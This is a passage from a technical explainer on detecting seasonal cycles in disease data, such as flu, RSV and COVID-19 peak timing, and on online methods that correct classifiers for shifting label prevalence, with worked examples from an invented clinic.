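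Both approaches are less reliable on disease data. *Photometric variability of massive young stellar objects. I* (2018), an astronomy paper, warns that the false alarm probability becomes less informative when noise is correlated over time, errors do not follow a bell curve, or the cycle is far from a sine wave. Flu counts often have all three problems. Shuffling also removes the resemblance between neighboring weeks, which makes chance peaks look rarer than they are. A better comparison is with simulated series in which each week resembles the last but there is no cycle.

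A low false alarm probability does not mean that the period is right, and the false alarm probability is not the probability that the data contain a cycle. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017) warns against misreading it.

The same guide suggests adding known signals to the data to measure how often an automated search detects them. An operator could add an artificial annual wave of two percentage points to a flat series with realistic noise. If the search finds it in only half of the trials, then failing to find a cycle of that size in the real data is weak evidence that none exists.

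### What the data cannot distinguish

The length of the record limits how finely a periodogram can separate frequencies. As Chen and colleagues show, a cycle appears in a record of length n as a peak of width 2/n. With five years of data, the peak of an annual cycle runs from 0.8 to 1.2 cycles a year, which corresponds to periods of 15 to 10 months. Two cycles whose frequencies differ by less than about 0.2 cycles a year tend to merge into one peak.

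With noisy counts, five years of data will often leave 11 or 13 months as plausible as 12, and analysts choose 12 because they know the seasons take a year. Twenty years of data would narrow the spectral peak to between 11.4 and 12.6 months. A single strong cycle in clean data can be located more precisely.

The spacing of the observations causes another problem, called aliasing. A true frequency f_t also appears at

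f_i = f_t + n f_w,

where f_w is the sampling frequency and n is any whole number. If a ward measures patients' temperatures once a day at 8 a.m., every reading falls at the same phase of the daily cycle. The cycle then adds a constant to the data and is invisible. If a laboratory samples every eight days, a weekly cycle looks like a slow one of 56 days, because 1/7 − 1/8 = 1/56.

Taking observations at varied times helps with aliasing, but taking more at the same spacing doesn't. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* recommends checking which aliases to expect by computing the periodogram again with every value replaced by 1 and without subtracting the mean. Peaks in this second periodogram come only from the timing of the observations.

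A single rise and fall cannot establish a period, because it could be a one-off outbreak or part of a cycle of any length. Two peaks give one interval, and a third peak gives a second interval to check whether the two match. For a five-year cycle, three peaks span ten years.

### Flu peaks that move by months

Knowing that flu has a period of one year helps little in predicting which week it will peak. CDC's *Peak weekly influenza-associated hospitalization rates, by season* lists the peak week for 14 US seasons from 2010–11 to 2024–25, excluding 2020–21. The earliest peak was in week 48, at the start of December 2022, and the latest was in weeks 16 and 17, at the end of April 2022. Of the 14 peaks, three came in December, three in January, four in February, three in March and one in April.

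The intervals between peaks varied just as much. Before the pandemic, they ranged from about 41 to 63 weeks. The late peak of April 2022 and the early one that followed were only about 31 weeks apart.

Flu is still tied to the calendar, since no peak in the list falls between May and November. A late season does not delay the ones after it, as it would if each epidemic started a fixed time after the last. The annual period is therefore reliable, but the phase in any given year is uncertain by weeks or months.

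In the tropics and subtropics, flu may not follow an annual cycle. *Predicting seasonal influenza outbreaks with regime shift-informed dynamics* notes that flu there comes in the rainy season or circulates all year with no distinct season. Where it circulates all year, a model that has learned a winter peak would not fit even if the peak were moved to another month.

### Disrupted, drifting and multi-year cycles

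Restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted several established cycles. RSV, which usually peaks in winter, was rare in the United States in the winter of 2020–21 and then surged the following summer. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* excludes 2020–21 and 2021–22 from a comparison of RSV and flu peak dates because the pandemic had altered the timing of both.

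RSV has since returned to the colder months, but the date of its peak still varies. Hospitalizations peaked in the week ending January 4 in 2025 and in the week ending February 21 in 2026. Earlier seasons typically peaked in December or January. An operator who used the 2025 date to predict the 2026 peak would have been seven weeks too early.

COVID-19 has not settled into a single annual wave. According to the CDC, US hospitalizations peaked at 4.2 per 100,000 people in the week ending January 4, 2025, at 2.6 in the week ending September 6, and at 2.0 in the week ending January 3, 2026. These peaks were 35 and 17 weeks apart, which does not fit a regular six-month cycle but might fit an annual cycle with two unequal peaks.

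The relative size of the two waves is also uncertain. According to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the winter wave of 2024–25 was smaller than the summer wave before it, and the same happened a year later. CDC suggests that immunity from summer infections may have reduced the winter wave. If so, the size of a wave depends on the previous wave, and a fixed seasonal curve cannot represent that dependence.

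Immunity also helps to explain cycles of several years. After a large epidemic, few people are susceptible, and it takes time for births and fading immunity to make another one possible. Whooping cough tends to surge every two to five years. *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a common bacterial cause of pneumonia, has epidemics every three to seven years. Training data from three quiet years would contain three complete annual cycles but no epidemic year.

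Pollen seasons in many temperate regions are starting earlier and lasting longer as the climate warms. If a peak comes one day earlier each year, it recurs every 364.24 days instead of every 365.24. No realistic record is long enough for a periodogram to separate those two periods, so plotting the date of each year's peak is a better way to find the shift.

Some festivals move within the solar year, but a calendar gives their dates in advance. Ramadan begins about 11 days earlier each year because the Islamic year has 354 or 355 days, and it takes about 33 years to pass through all the seasons. It can change mealtimes, sleep and clinic attendance, so a model that learned its effect as an April effect would soon apply it to the wrong weeks. A feature such as the number of days since the start of Ramadan removes the need to estimate a period. The Lunar New Year and Easter also move, but each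 stays within a window of about a month.

### How well forecasters predict the timing

Specialist forecasts indicate roughly how much of this uncertainty is avoidable. In FluSight, a collaboration run by CDC, research teams predict weekly US flu hospital admissions, and CDC combines their predictions into one ensemble forecast. The main target is the number of admissions, so the published evaluations test timing indirectly, through the weeks when admissions start to rise or fall.

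Flu admissions are hardest to forecast as they climb toward their peak. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, checked how often the true figure for each state or territory fell inside the ensemble's 95% interval. Over the 2022–23 season, 81% did. In late November 2022, as admissions climbed toward their early peak, only 29% fell inside the intervals issued one week ahead. For forecasts issued four weeks ahead, the share fell to 15% in the worst week.

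The ensemble was still useful on average. Its overall score, which penalizes wide intervals and missed values, was 18% better in 2021–22 and 23% better in 2022–23 than that of a baseline that mostly repeated the latest figure. Many individual models did worse than the baseline, including 16 of the 21 that teams submitted for evaluation in the first season.

The next season had more typical timing, but its turning points were still hard to forecast. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Coverage was lowest in the week ending December 30, when admissions peaked. In the same evaluation, the ensemble outperformed 27 of the 28 models.

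Two years later, hospitalizations peaked in the week ending December 27, 2025. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) used data through January 3, a week after the peak. It forecast a stable or uncertain trend, with 18,100 to 64,300 admissions in the week ending January 24. CDC also warned that forecast performance had declined in the previous weeks, as admissions rose.

Forecasts made before the respiratory season predicted the timing of the flu and COVID-19 peaks better than that of the RSV peak. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025), users of the forecasting site judged the week of January 4 the most likely peak for all three diseases, and gave flu a 30% chance of peaking in February or March. Flu and COVID-19 peaked within about two weeks of that date, but RSV did not peak until late February.

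CDC's August 2025 scenarios for COVID-19 were also close on the date of the winter peak. Their median date was January 10, about a week after the actual peak, but they overestimated the peak's size.

Local forecasts of the peak date can be accurate too. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) reports that a model for four hospitals in Santiago, Chile, often predicted the peak date more than a month ahead, with excellent precision at two weeks. Estimates of the peak's size were reliable only about ten days ahead. The tests were retrospective and covered only 2023 and 2024, so they included few unusual seasons.

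*Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* compared several methods in Hong Kong, where flu is less regular. The best one predicted the peak to within a week 78% of the time when the predicted peak was one week away, and 57% of the time when it was four weeks away. An operator can therefore get useful warning of a peak a few weeks ahead, but forecasts are least dependable during the rapid changes that matter most for a fixed model.

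### What a wrong date costs

The harm from a wrong phase is easiest to calculate for a sine-shaped cycle. Suppose the true prevalence is

π(t) = m + A sin(ωt),

where m is the yearly average, A is the amplitude and ω is 2π divided by the period. The operator predicts it from a copy of the right size and shape that runs late by an angle φ, with 360° for a full cycle. The error is

A sin(ωt) − A sin(ωt − φ) = 2A sin(φ/2) cos(ωt − φ/2).

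Suppose a quantity follows the seasonal wave m + A sin(ωt), and an operator predicts it with a copy of that wave that runs late by a phase φ. The error is also a wave, with amplitude 2A sin(φ/2). If the operator ignored the season and always predicted the average, m, the error would be A sin(ωt), with amplitude A. The late copy is worse than the average once 2 sin(φ/2) exceeds 1, which happens when φ exceeds 60°, or two months in a yearly cycle. The same limit applies to a copy that runs early.

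For a clinic where flu's prevalence has an amplitude of 6 percentage points, the largest errors are:

| Copy is late by | Error amplitude | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.24 A | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 0.52 A | 3.1 |
| 2 months | 1.00 A | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 1.41 A | 8.5 |
| 6 months | 2.00 A | 12.0 |

When the delay is short, the errors are largest about halfway up and halfway down the wave, where prevalence changes fastest. The error is small near the peak, so checking only in the peak week would make the copy look more accurate than it is.

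Narrow peaks tolerate much less delay. Suppose prevalence is higher by h for w weeks of the year and flat otherwise. A copy that is late by d weeks, with d no greater than w, misses the first d weeks of the epidemic and predicts d extra weeks at the end, so its squared errors add up to 2dh². Those of the yearly average add up to h²w(1 − w/52). The copy is worse when

d > (w/2)(1 − w/52).

For a peak five weeks wide, like that of flu-like illness in 2025–26, the limit is about two and a quarter weeks.

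CDC's 14 peak dates suggest how often a copy of last year's curve would pass these limits. Across the 12 pairs of consecutive seasons, the peak moved by more than two months in four pairs and by more than two and a quarter weeks in nine. If flu has a narrow peak, then in most years the yearly average would have had a smaller squared error than a copy of the previous season.

As a compromise, the operator can keep the seasonal curve but reduce its swing. If the operator multiplies the copy's amplitude by k, the squared amplitude of the error becomes A²(1 + k² − 2k cos φ), which is smallest at k = cos φ. When φ is unknown, the best k is the average of cos φ over past seasons. For the 12 flu pairs, treated as sine waves, that average is 0.59. The typical error would have been 0.90A with a full copy and 0.80A with a copy at 59% of the swing. Both figures come from hindsight, since k was chosen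 and tested on the same seasons.

Forecasters use a similar hedge. The *season summary 2025 presentation* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simple model that bases its prediction on a seven-week window around the same week of past seasons. The group then takes a weighted combination of that prediction and a straight-line projection of the last four weeks, which brings in the current season's timing.

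### Learning unknown periods by trial

Many adaptation methods, such as Fourier learning, need the period as an input, though the online correction method ATLAS-ADA can run with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues' policy estimates the periods itself. It applies to a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the option chosen, as when a shop tries out several prices. In this version, each option's average reward repeats with its own period, and the decision-maker doesn't know the periods or the average rewards in advance.

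In the first stage, the policy tries each option n times in a row and computes a periodogram of that option's rewards. It then sets a threshold high enough to exclude the peaks that noise and leakage would probably produce. Leakage is the spread of a cycle's strength into other frequencies, which happens because the record is finite.

The policy takes the highest peak above the threshold and matches it to the nearest frequency that a whole-number period could produce. It then removes a band of frequencies around the match and searches for the next peak, stopping when none is left above the threshold. The estimated period is the least common multiple of the periods found, which is the shortest time in which each completes a whole number of cycles.

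Chen and colleagues illustrate this with rewards that average 3 + 3 sin(πt/2) + 3 cos(πt), plus a little noise. From 50 observations, the search finds cycles of two and four steps, which combine to a period of four. They put the probability of a correct answer at 0.983 or more. But the example does not meet their conditions. With the settings they use, the guarantee covers only periods below about 3.1 steps, and the list of candidate frequencies does not include one cycle in four steps. A period of four would need at least 73 observations.

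The second stage uses the estimated periods to choose between options. It estimates a separate average reward for each phase of each option's cycle, so an option with a weekly cycle needs seven estimates. At every step, the policy compares the options at their current phases. If the estimate for one of them is too uncertain, it tries that option. Otherwise, it drops the options that are clearly worse and compares the rest again with a stricter limit on uncertainty, repeating this until it makes a choice. It also reuses the rewards from the first stage.

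Tracking each option's phase separately requires much less data when the periods differ. If one option has a period of 7 days and another a period of 30, their joint pattern repeats only every 210 days, but the policy has to learn only 7 + 30 = 37 averages.

The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, here the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option at every moment. Over N decisions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than

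√(N × (T_1 + … + T_K)),

where T_k is the period of option k. No policy can guarantee growth slower than √(N × the longest period), so the result is within a factor of √K of the best possible. Because the total grows with the square root of N, the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero, even though the rewards never stop changing.

However, the proof requires a lot of data, because n must be large enough that the period is below about √n / 2. For an annual cycle in monthly data, that means at least 601 observations of each option, or 50 years. For a daily cycle in hourly data, it means at least 2,353 observations of each option, or 98 days.

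The recommended settings also limit the first stage to a small part of the total, so with two options, a 24-hour cycle would need more than 10.6 million hourly decisions, or about 1,200 years. The proof requires this many decisions, but the search may well succeed with fewer, as in the 50-step example. An operator would do better to set the length of the first stage directly and use coarser time steps, such as four blocks a day.

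The policy also requires a fixed period that is a whole number of steps. A year is 365.24 days or about 52.18 weeks, so after ten years a 52-week cycle is nearly two weeks out of phase. Because the period is fixed, the policy also can't handle a flu season that comes six weeks late.

### Learning cycles of varying length

Some cycles have no fixed period. Pierson, Althoff and Leskovec (2018), in *Modeling Individual Cyclic Variation in Human Behavior*, developed a method for cycles that differ between people and from one repetition to the next, such as the menstrual cycle. The method is a version of the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes over time and determines how likely each observation is.

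In the cyclic version, everyone passes through the same states in the same order and then returns to the first. When a person enters a state, the model draws the number of days they stay there from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, so cycles can vary in length. Each state has its own probabilities for the observed features and for missing data.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each person is to be in each state on each day and updating the typical duration and features of the states. All the data contribute to one model, so a person with sparse records benefits from everyone else's. The model then finds each person's most likely sequence of states, and the cycle length is the time taken to return to the same state.

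Pierson and colleagues tested the method on 9,885 users of a menstrual tracking app. The model received 19 yes-or-no features, such as pain, mood and sleep, but nothing about bleeding, which marked the true start of each cycle. The comparison covered users with at least five recorded cycles:

| Method | Estimated typical cycle | Average error per user |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 28.0 days | – |
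| Cyclic hidden Markov model | 29.0 days | 3.6 days |
| Autocorrelation | 19.0 days | 9.9 days |
| Fourier transform | 14.8 days | 11.9 days |

The simpler methods lost accuracy mainly because of noise and gaps in the data. In simulations with very little noise, autocorrelation and the Fourier transform were about as accurate as the new model. Gaps can also be informative, because users opened the app more often when their menstrual period was starting, and the model could use that pattern.

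The method also found a weekly cycle in the sleep and activity records of 6,882 people without being given the day of the week. The most common cycle length was seven days, with one state lasting 4.9 days on average and the other 2.2, close to the lengths of the working week and the weekend.

However, the model needs a rough starting guess of the cycle length. In simulations, it found the true length only when the guess was within about 50% of it, which for a 28-day cycle means between about 14 and 42 days. Pierson and colleagues had such a guess for both real datasets. They do not report how accurate a constant guess of 28 days for every user would have been, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy on individual users came from their own data. When the cycle length is unknown, they recommend fitting the model from several starting values and keeping the best fit.

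The fitting procedure also produces a cycle when there is none. Pierson and colleagues advise comparing the result with prior knowledge, but an operator looking for an unknown cycle may have little prior knowledge to use. The operator can also shuffle the days within each person's record and fit the model again. If the model fits the shuffled data about as well, the cycle is probably not real.

Whether this kind of model suits a data stream depends on what sets the timing. When one menstrual cycle starts late, the cycles that follow are delayed too. If cycle lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 days, the error in a prediction nine cycles ahead has a standard deviation of 9 days, about a third of a 28-day cycle. The error of a fixed-period forecast then often exceeds the one-sixth limit, so the operator has to keep re-estimating the phase from new observations.

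A delay in one flu season does not carry over to the next, because flu's timing is tied to winter. After the late peak of April 2022, a cyclic hidden Markov model with no information about the date would have predicted the next peak about a year later, in spring 2023, but it came at the start of December 2022.

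## Correcting predictions for current prevalence without labels

The prior-odds correction needs the current prevalence, which an operator can estimate only roughly from the time of year. Confirmed diagnoses would show the prevalence, but they may arrive weeks after the visit, and many patients never take a test. An operator can still estimate it from the model's predictions or from local disease surveillance.

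### Working backward from the model's calls

At the invented clinic, the classifier is right for 85% of patients with flu and 85% of patients with hay fever. Suppose it calls flu in 22% of June patients. The true share is lower, because many of those calls are false. If a share π of the patients have flu, the share of flu calls is

0.85 × π + 0.15 × (1 − π) = 0.15 + 0.70 × π.

Setting this equal to 0.22 gives π = (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.70, a prevalence of 10%.

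Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They acknowledge that epidemiologists had a version of it by 1966. For any number of classes, the steps are:

1. Run the model on labeled cases that played no part in its training. For each true class j, record the share of cases that the model assigns to each class i. These shares form the confusion matrix C.
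2. Run the unchanged model on recent unlabeled cases and record c, the share of calls for each class.
3. Solve c = Cq for q, the current share of each class.
4. Put q into the prior-odds rule.

The method rests on three assumptions. The shift must be a pure label shift, so that the error rates in C still hold. Every class that now occurs must also occur in the training data. C must be invertible, which it is not if the model cannot tell two classes apart. The method still works if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated or developers altered the class mix in training, because neither affects the calculation.

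The correction can also raise the estimate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and they suspect the true figure is higher. If the model detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other patients, it would flag 0.1% of patients at the training prevalence. The corrected estimate of prevalence for January would then be 9.9%.

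### How precise the estimate is

With 100 June patients, the share of flu calls has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 raises this to about 6 points, so the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from zero to just over 20%. With 1,000 patients, the standard error after dividing is about 2 points.

A weaker classifier needs far more patients to give an equally precise estimate. If it were right for only 60% of patients with each disease, the divisor would be 0.20 instead of 0.70, and the standard error with 100 patients would be 25 points.

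Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With high probability, the squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class shares is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here n is the number of labeled cases, m the number of unlabeled ones, k the number of classes, and w the list of true ratios. The quantity σ measures how well the classifier separates the classes, and it is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish two of them.

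The term with n is easy to overlook. If the 85% figure for hay fever comes from 400 labeled patients, its standard error is 1.8 points, which adds about 2.3 points of uncertainty to the June estimate. Collecting data from more June patients does not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. In about one June week in twenty, a sample of 100 patients would include 15 or fewer flu calls, making the estimated prevalence zero or negative. A prevalence of zero would make the corrected model rule out flu for everyone, so the operator should set a small positive minimum for the estimate.

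Using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls keeps more of the information in each case. Under the bell-curve assumption, the invented model gives flu patients an average flu probability of 79% and hay-fever patients 21%. These averages replace 0.85 and 0.15 in the formula.

Another method, expectation-maximization, starts from the training prevalence, applies the prior-odds rule to every recent patient, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new prevalence. It repeats the correction and averaging with each new prevalence until the estimate stops changing. This method does depend on good calibration.

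### Updating after every patient

Wu and colleagues apply the same calculation to a single patient. The share of flu calls is then either 1 or 0, so the estimated prevalence is (1 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 1.21 after a flu call and (0 − 0.15) / 0.70 = −0.21 after a hay-fever call. Neither is a possible prevalence, but in June the classifier calls flu for 22% of patients, and

0.22 × 1.21 + 0.78 × (−0.21) = 0.10.

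The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many patients is the true value.

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each class, weighted by prevalence, so an unbiased estimate of prevalence gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. For example, the June-corrected model misses 51% of flu patients and misclassifies 1.8% of hay-fever patients. Its estimated error rate is 61% when the prediction is flu and −9% when it is hay fever, and across patients these estimates average to the true 7%. An algorithm can therefore learn which correction works best without being given any diagnoses.

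The first of Wu and colleagues' two algorithms, online gradient descent, keeps a working value of the prevalence and uses it in the prior-odds rule. After each patient, the algorithm estimates whether a higher or lower value would reduce the error rate and adjusts the value slightly in that direction. If the new value is outside the possible range, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest possible value.

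The error rate on a finite set of labeled cases changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues get around this by comparing the error at nearby values or by using a smoother loss, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the true class.

Follow The History, the second algorithm, is simpler. It averages all the one-patient estimates so far and uses the result as the prevalence for the next patient.

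Both come with a limit on regret, here the average extra error per patient compared with the best single correction for the whole period. Over T patients and M classes, the limits are

- L√(2/T) for online gradient descent, on average, and
- 2L ln T / T + 4Lc√(M ln T / T) for Follow The History, with high probability.

L limits how steeply the error rate changes with the assumed prevalence, and c grows with the size of the largest single-patient estimate. Both limits shrink toward zero as the number of patients grows.

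The guarantee for online gradient descent assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the assumed prevalence, so it has no separate dips where the algorithm could get stuck. The guarantee for Follow The History assumes that the true prevalence is always the best value to use in the correction. This second assumption holds for a model with perfect probabilities and roughly for an accurate, well-calibrated one.

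### Why a moving average can miss the season

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mix alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats, with every other class at 5%. They also tried a moving window, which averages only the latest estimates. The table gives the percentage of errors over 100,000 images:

| Method | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
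|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best single correction | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Follow The History | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Online gradient descent (smooth loss) | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |
| Window of 100 images | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 images | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Window of 10,000 images | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |

The Follow The History algorithm and online gradient descent did about as well as the best single correction, as the theory predicts. A window much shorter than the period removed up to 3.8 points of error, but one as long as the period did worse than the best single correction and, in one case, worse than no correction.

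The likely cause is lag. If each mix lasts as long as the window, just after a switch the window contains only images from the previous mix. If prevalence follows a smooth annual wave, a window longer than about four and a half months estimates it less accurately than a constant yearly average.

Short windows, by contrast, are noisy. Wu and colleagues tested the methods on 58,437 computer-science papers in 23 subject categories, the mix of which changed over the years. A window of 100 papers had an error of 30.1%, compared with 27.2% for the fixed model and 25.5% for online gradient descent, which they recommend as the most reliable choice.

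An operator can estimate a suitable window from the clinic's size. Suppose flu's prevalence follows a wave from 4% to 16%, 100 patients arrive each week, and the classifier correctly classifies 85% of each class. The best window is about six weeks, which gives a typical error in estimated prevalence of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the yearly average. At the hypothetical clinic, where prevalence swings between 10% and 90%, the best window is about two weeks because lag causes much larger errors.

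### Competing with the best model for each moment

Matching the best single correction is a weak standard when prevalence is cyclical. At the hypothetical clinic, half the patients have flu, both in the training data and over a full year. The best single correction is therefore none at all, and a method could meet Wu and colleagues' standard by leaving the model's predictions unchanged.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, make this objection and use dynamic regret instead:

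Σ R_t(w_t) − Σ min_w R_t(w).

R_t(w) is the expected loss of a model with parameters w in round t. The first sum is the loss of the models the method used, and the second is the loss of the best model for each round.

Bai and colleagues also doubt the convexity assumption, because the corrected model's choice of the most probable class changes abruptly. Their method instead updates the model's own parameters. It weights each class in the labeled training data by its estimated current prevalence, then takes a step that reduces the weighted loss. The expected loss is then convex for models such as logistic regression.

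The best size for that step depends on how much prevalence will change, which nobody knows in advance. Larger steps respond faster to changes but also follow more of the noise. ATLAS, short for Adapting To LAbel Shift, runs several copies of the model at once, each with twice the step size of the one before. It predicts with a weighted average of the copies' parameters, giving more weight to copies with a lower estimated loss so far. It needs nine copies for 10,000 rounds.

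The total dynamic regret of ATLAS grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a constant factor, where V is the total movement in the class shares over T rounds. ATLAS doesn't need V as an input. No method can guarantee slower growth in the worst case.

For a recurring cycle, this guarantee does not improve with time. At the invented clinic, V increases by 3.2 each year because both diseases' shares move by 0.8 twice a year. After ten years, V and T are both ten times as large as after one year, so the guaranteed loss per round is the same. Switching from weekly to daily rounds would roughly halve it. To do better from year to year, a method has to use the fact that the cycle repeats.

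### Reusing earlier cycles

ATLAS-ADA adds a hint, which is a guess at the next round's loss based on the data so far. Each copy first takes its usual step using the latest estimate, then a second step toward parameters that would do well if the hint were right. The hint also affects the weights on the copies.

The guarantee becomes V^(1/3) × G^(1/3) × T^(1/3), where G measures how far the hints are from the losses they predict. Accurate hints make G small. Even with poor hints, G grows no faster than T, so the guarantee grows no faster than the one for ATLAS.

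Bai and colleagues tested four kinds of hint on artificial data with three classes. In the square shift, the mix switched abruptly between equal thirds and a single class. In the sine shift it moved smoothly between the same extremes. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds of 100 cases each:

| Method | Square shift | Sine shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 7.87% | 7.34% |
| Follow The History | 6.50% | 6.36% |
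| One copy with one step size | 6.17% | 6.37% |
| ATLAS | 4.27% | 5.75% |
| ATLAS-ADA, recent window | 4.68% | 5.78% |
| ATLAS-ADA, recurring patterns | 3.46% | 5.58% |
| ATLAS-ADA, periodic | 3.39% | 5.53% |
| ATLAS-ADA, current unlabeled cases | 3.33% | 5.48% |

The periodic hint reduced ATLAS's error under the square shift by about a fifth. The hint from the current round's unlabeled cases did slightly better and needs no period, but it requires a batch of cases before the model predicts. With one case per round, the hint that groups past estimates into recurring patterns had the lowest error, 5.07%, compared with 5.27% for the periodic hint and 6.03% for ATLAS.

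These gains are probably larger than a clinic would see. In half of the square shift's rounds, every case belonged to one class, so a method that recognized those rounds could make almost no errors in them. The sine shift is more like a seasonal change, and with that shift the periodic hint improved on ATLAS by only 0.2 points.

On six image and text datasets with a square shift and ten cases per round, ATLAS reduced the fixed model's error by 0.75 to 9 percentage points. Adding the recurring-patterns hint reduced the error by at most another 0.6 points. A long-term trend can also reverse the ranking of ATLAS and Follow The History. When the artificial class mix moved steadily in one direction, Follow The History had an error of 4.70%, compared with 5.44% for ATLAS.

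Bai and colleagues also tested the effect of using the wrong period. The true period was 40 rounds, and they varied the length of the buffer of past rounds used for the periodic hint. Buffer lengths that were multiples of 40 gave clearly better results than ATLAS without a hint, and other lengths gave about the same results.

An operator who is unsure of the period can therefore try a periodic hint at little risk. However, the experiment used a cycle that repeated exactly. It did not test a cycle like flu's, where the assumed period may be right on average but the peak moves by weeks. In that case, even the correct buffer would often retrieve the wrong phase.

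### Methods since 2023

In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) keep the original model. An online regression algorithm tracks prevalence from the noisy estimates, and the prior-odds rule uses the result to correct the model's probabilities. The regression combines averages that start at different times, so it can use a long history while prevalence is steady and a short one after a change. The method has the same optimal rate as ATLAS without requiring convexity, and it works with models that gradient steps cannot update, such as random forests.

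Baby and colleagues got much worse results for ATLAS than Bai and colleagues did. On artificial data with a sine shift, ATLAS had an error of 7.5%, against 8.2% for the unadapted model and 5.4% for the regression method. Baby and colleagues used 1,000 rounds of ten cases and held back fewer labeled cases for adaptation. ATLAS improved with more labeled data, while the regression method did about equally well with little, which is an advantage for a clinic that wants to use most of its labeled cases for training.

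But the regression method hardly beat Follow The History under the sine shift. On satellite images of land cover, both had an error of 9.6%, compared with 13% for the unadapted model and 4.1% for a correction that used the true prevalence. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on knowing the cycle's phase, which neither method could estimate well from so few cases. If the cycle followed Bai and colleagues' default, it lasted only about 30 rounds, or 300 cases.

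*An adaptive transfer learning perspective on classification in non-stationary environments* (Reeve, 2024) proves a limit on both the average extra error and the extra error at each individual time, such as a peak week.

*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) adds updates to the part of a neural network that extracts features from the inputs. Its guarantee has separate terms for the quality of the updated features and the error in estimating prevalence, so better features help even if the prevalence estimate doesn't improve. The method also covers generalized label shift, in which the inputs within a class may change as long as some representation of them stays stable.

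*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) adapts models on 100 devices, each with its own pattern of shift. The devices share part of what they learn, as in Google's keyboard system. Each device estimates prevalence by the black-box method and sets its step size from how much its average predictions and average features have changed since the last batch. With a sine-shaped label shift on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 70.5% for the best of three fixed step sizes.

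### When the symptoms change too

All of these guarantees assume that each class looks the same as it did in the labeled data, though generalized label shift is a partial exception. Suppose 10% of June patients still have flu, but the classifier now recognizes only 75% of hay-fever patients because another infection has given many of them a fever. It predicts flu for 0.85 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 31% of patients. The formula then gives (0.31 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 23%, more than twice the true prevalence. The prior odds used in the correction would be 2.7 times their true value, and adding more patients would make the estimate look more certain without correcting the error.

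The two winters in Novi Sad show that the error can be even larger in real data. In the first winter, fever alone, used as a crude flu classifier, had a sensitivity of about 89% and a false-positive rate of about 23%. In the second winter, about 40% of patients had a fever, so the formula, using the first winter's rates, would put the prevalence of flu at about a quarter, when it was actually 3.8%. A model with more inputs would probably do better, but the same change in the patients without flu would still affect it.

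Park and colleagues tested a violation of the label-shift assumption by varying how corrupted the images were while keeping the class mix the same. On CIFAR-10, with corruption varying in a sine pattern, Follow The History classified 22.9% of images correctly and ATLAS 13.2%, compared with 64.8% for Fed-ADE. But the first two methods also did poorly in the study's test of pure label shift, at 40.3% and 43.7%, so the broken assumption alone cannot explain their low scores.

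With two classes and one threshold, an operator cannot tell from the share of cases classified as flu whether label shift holds, because any share from 15% to 85% corresponds to some possible prevalence. The operator can estimate prevalence again using a second threshold. If label shift holds, the two estimates should match apart from noise.

For example, if the model diagnoses flu only when its score is above 0.9, it detects 49% of flu patients and wrongly flags 1.8% of the others. Suppose the scores of all hay-fever patients rose enough that the usual threshold correctly recognized only 75% of them. The stricter threshold would then give an estimated prevalence of 14%, while the usual one would give 23%. With 1,000 patients, that gap is about four standard errors, but with 100 it could easily be due to chance.

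Late diagnoses are still useful. If June's diagnoses arrive in August, the operator can calculate June's error rates and replace the old confusion matrix if they have changed. The diagnoses should cover a representative sample of patients, since doctors tend to test those whose symptoms already suggest flu.

### Taking prevalence from local surveillance

Surveillance data do not depend on the model's error rates. In *Use of population health data to refine diagnostic decision-making for pertussis*, Fine, Reis and colleagues (2010) studied 443 infants whom doctors had tested for whooping cough between 2003 and 2007. They compared models using clinical data alone, recent local incidence alone, and both. Whooping cough suits this approach because its epidemics come every few years, so the time of year is a poor guide to current risk.

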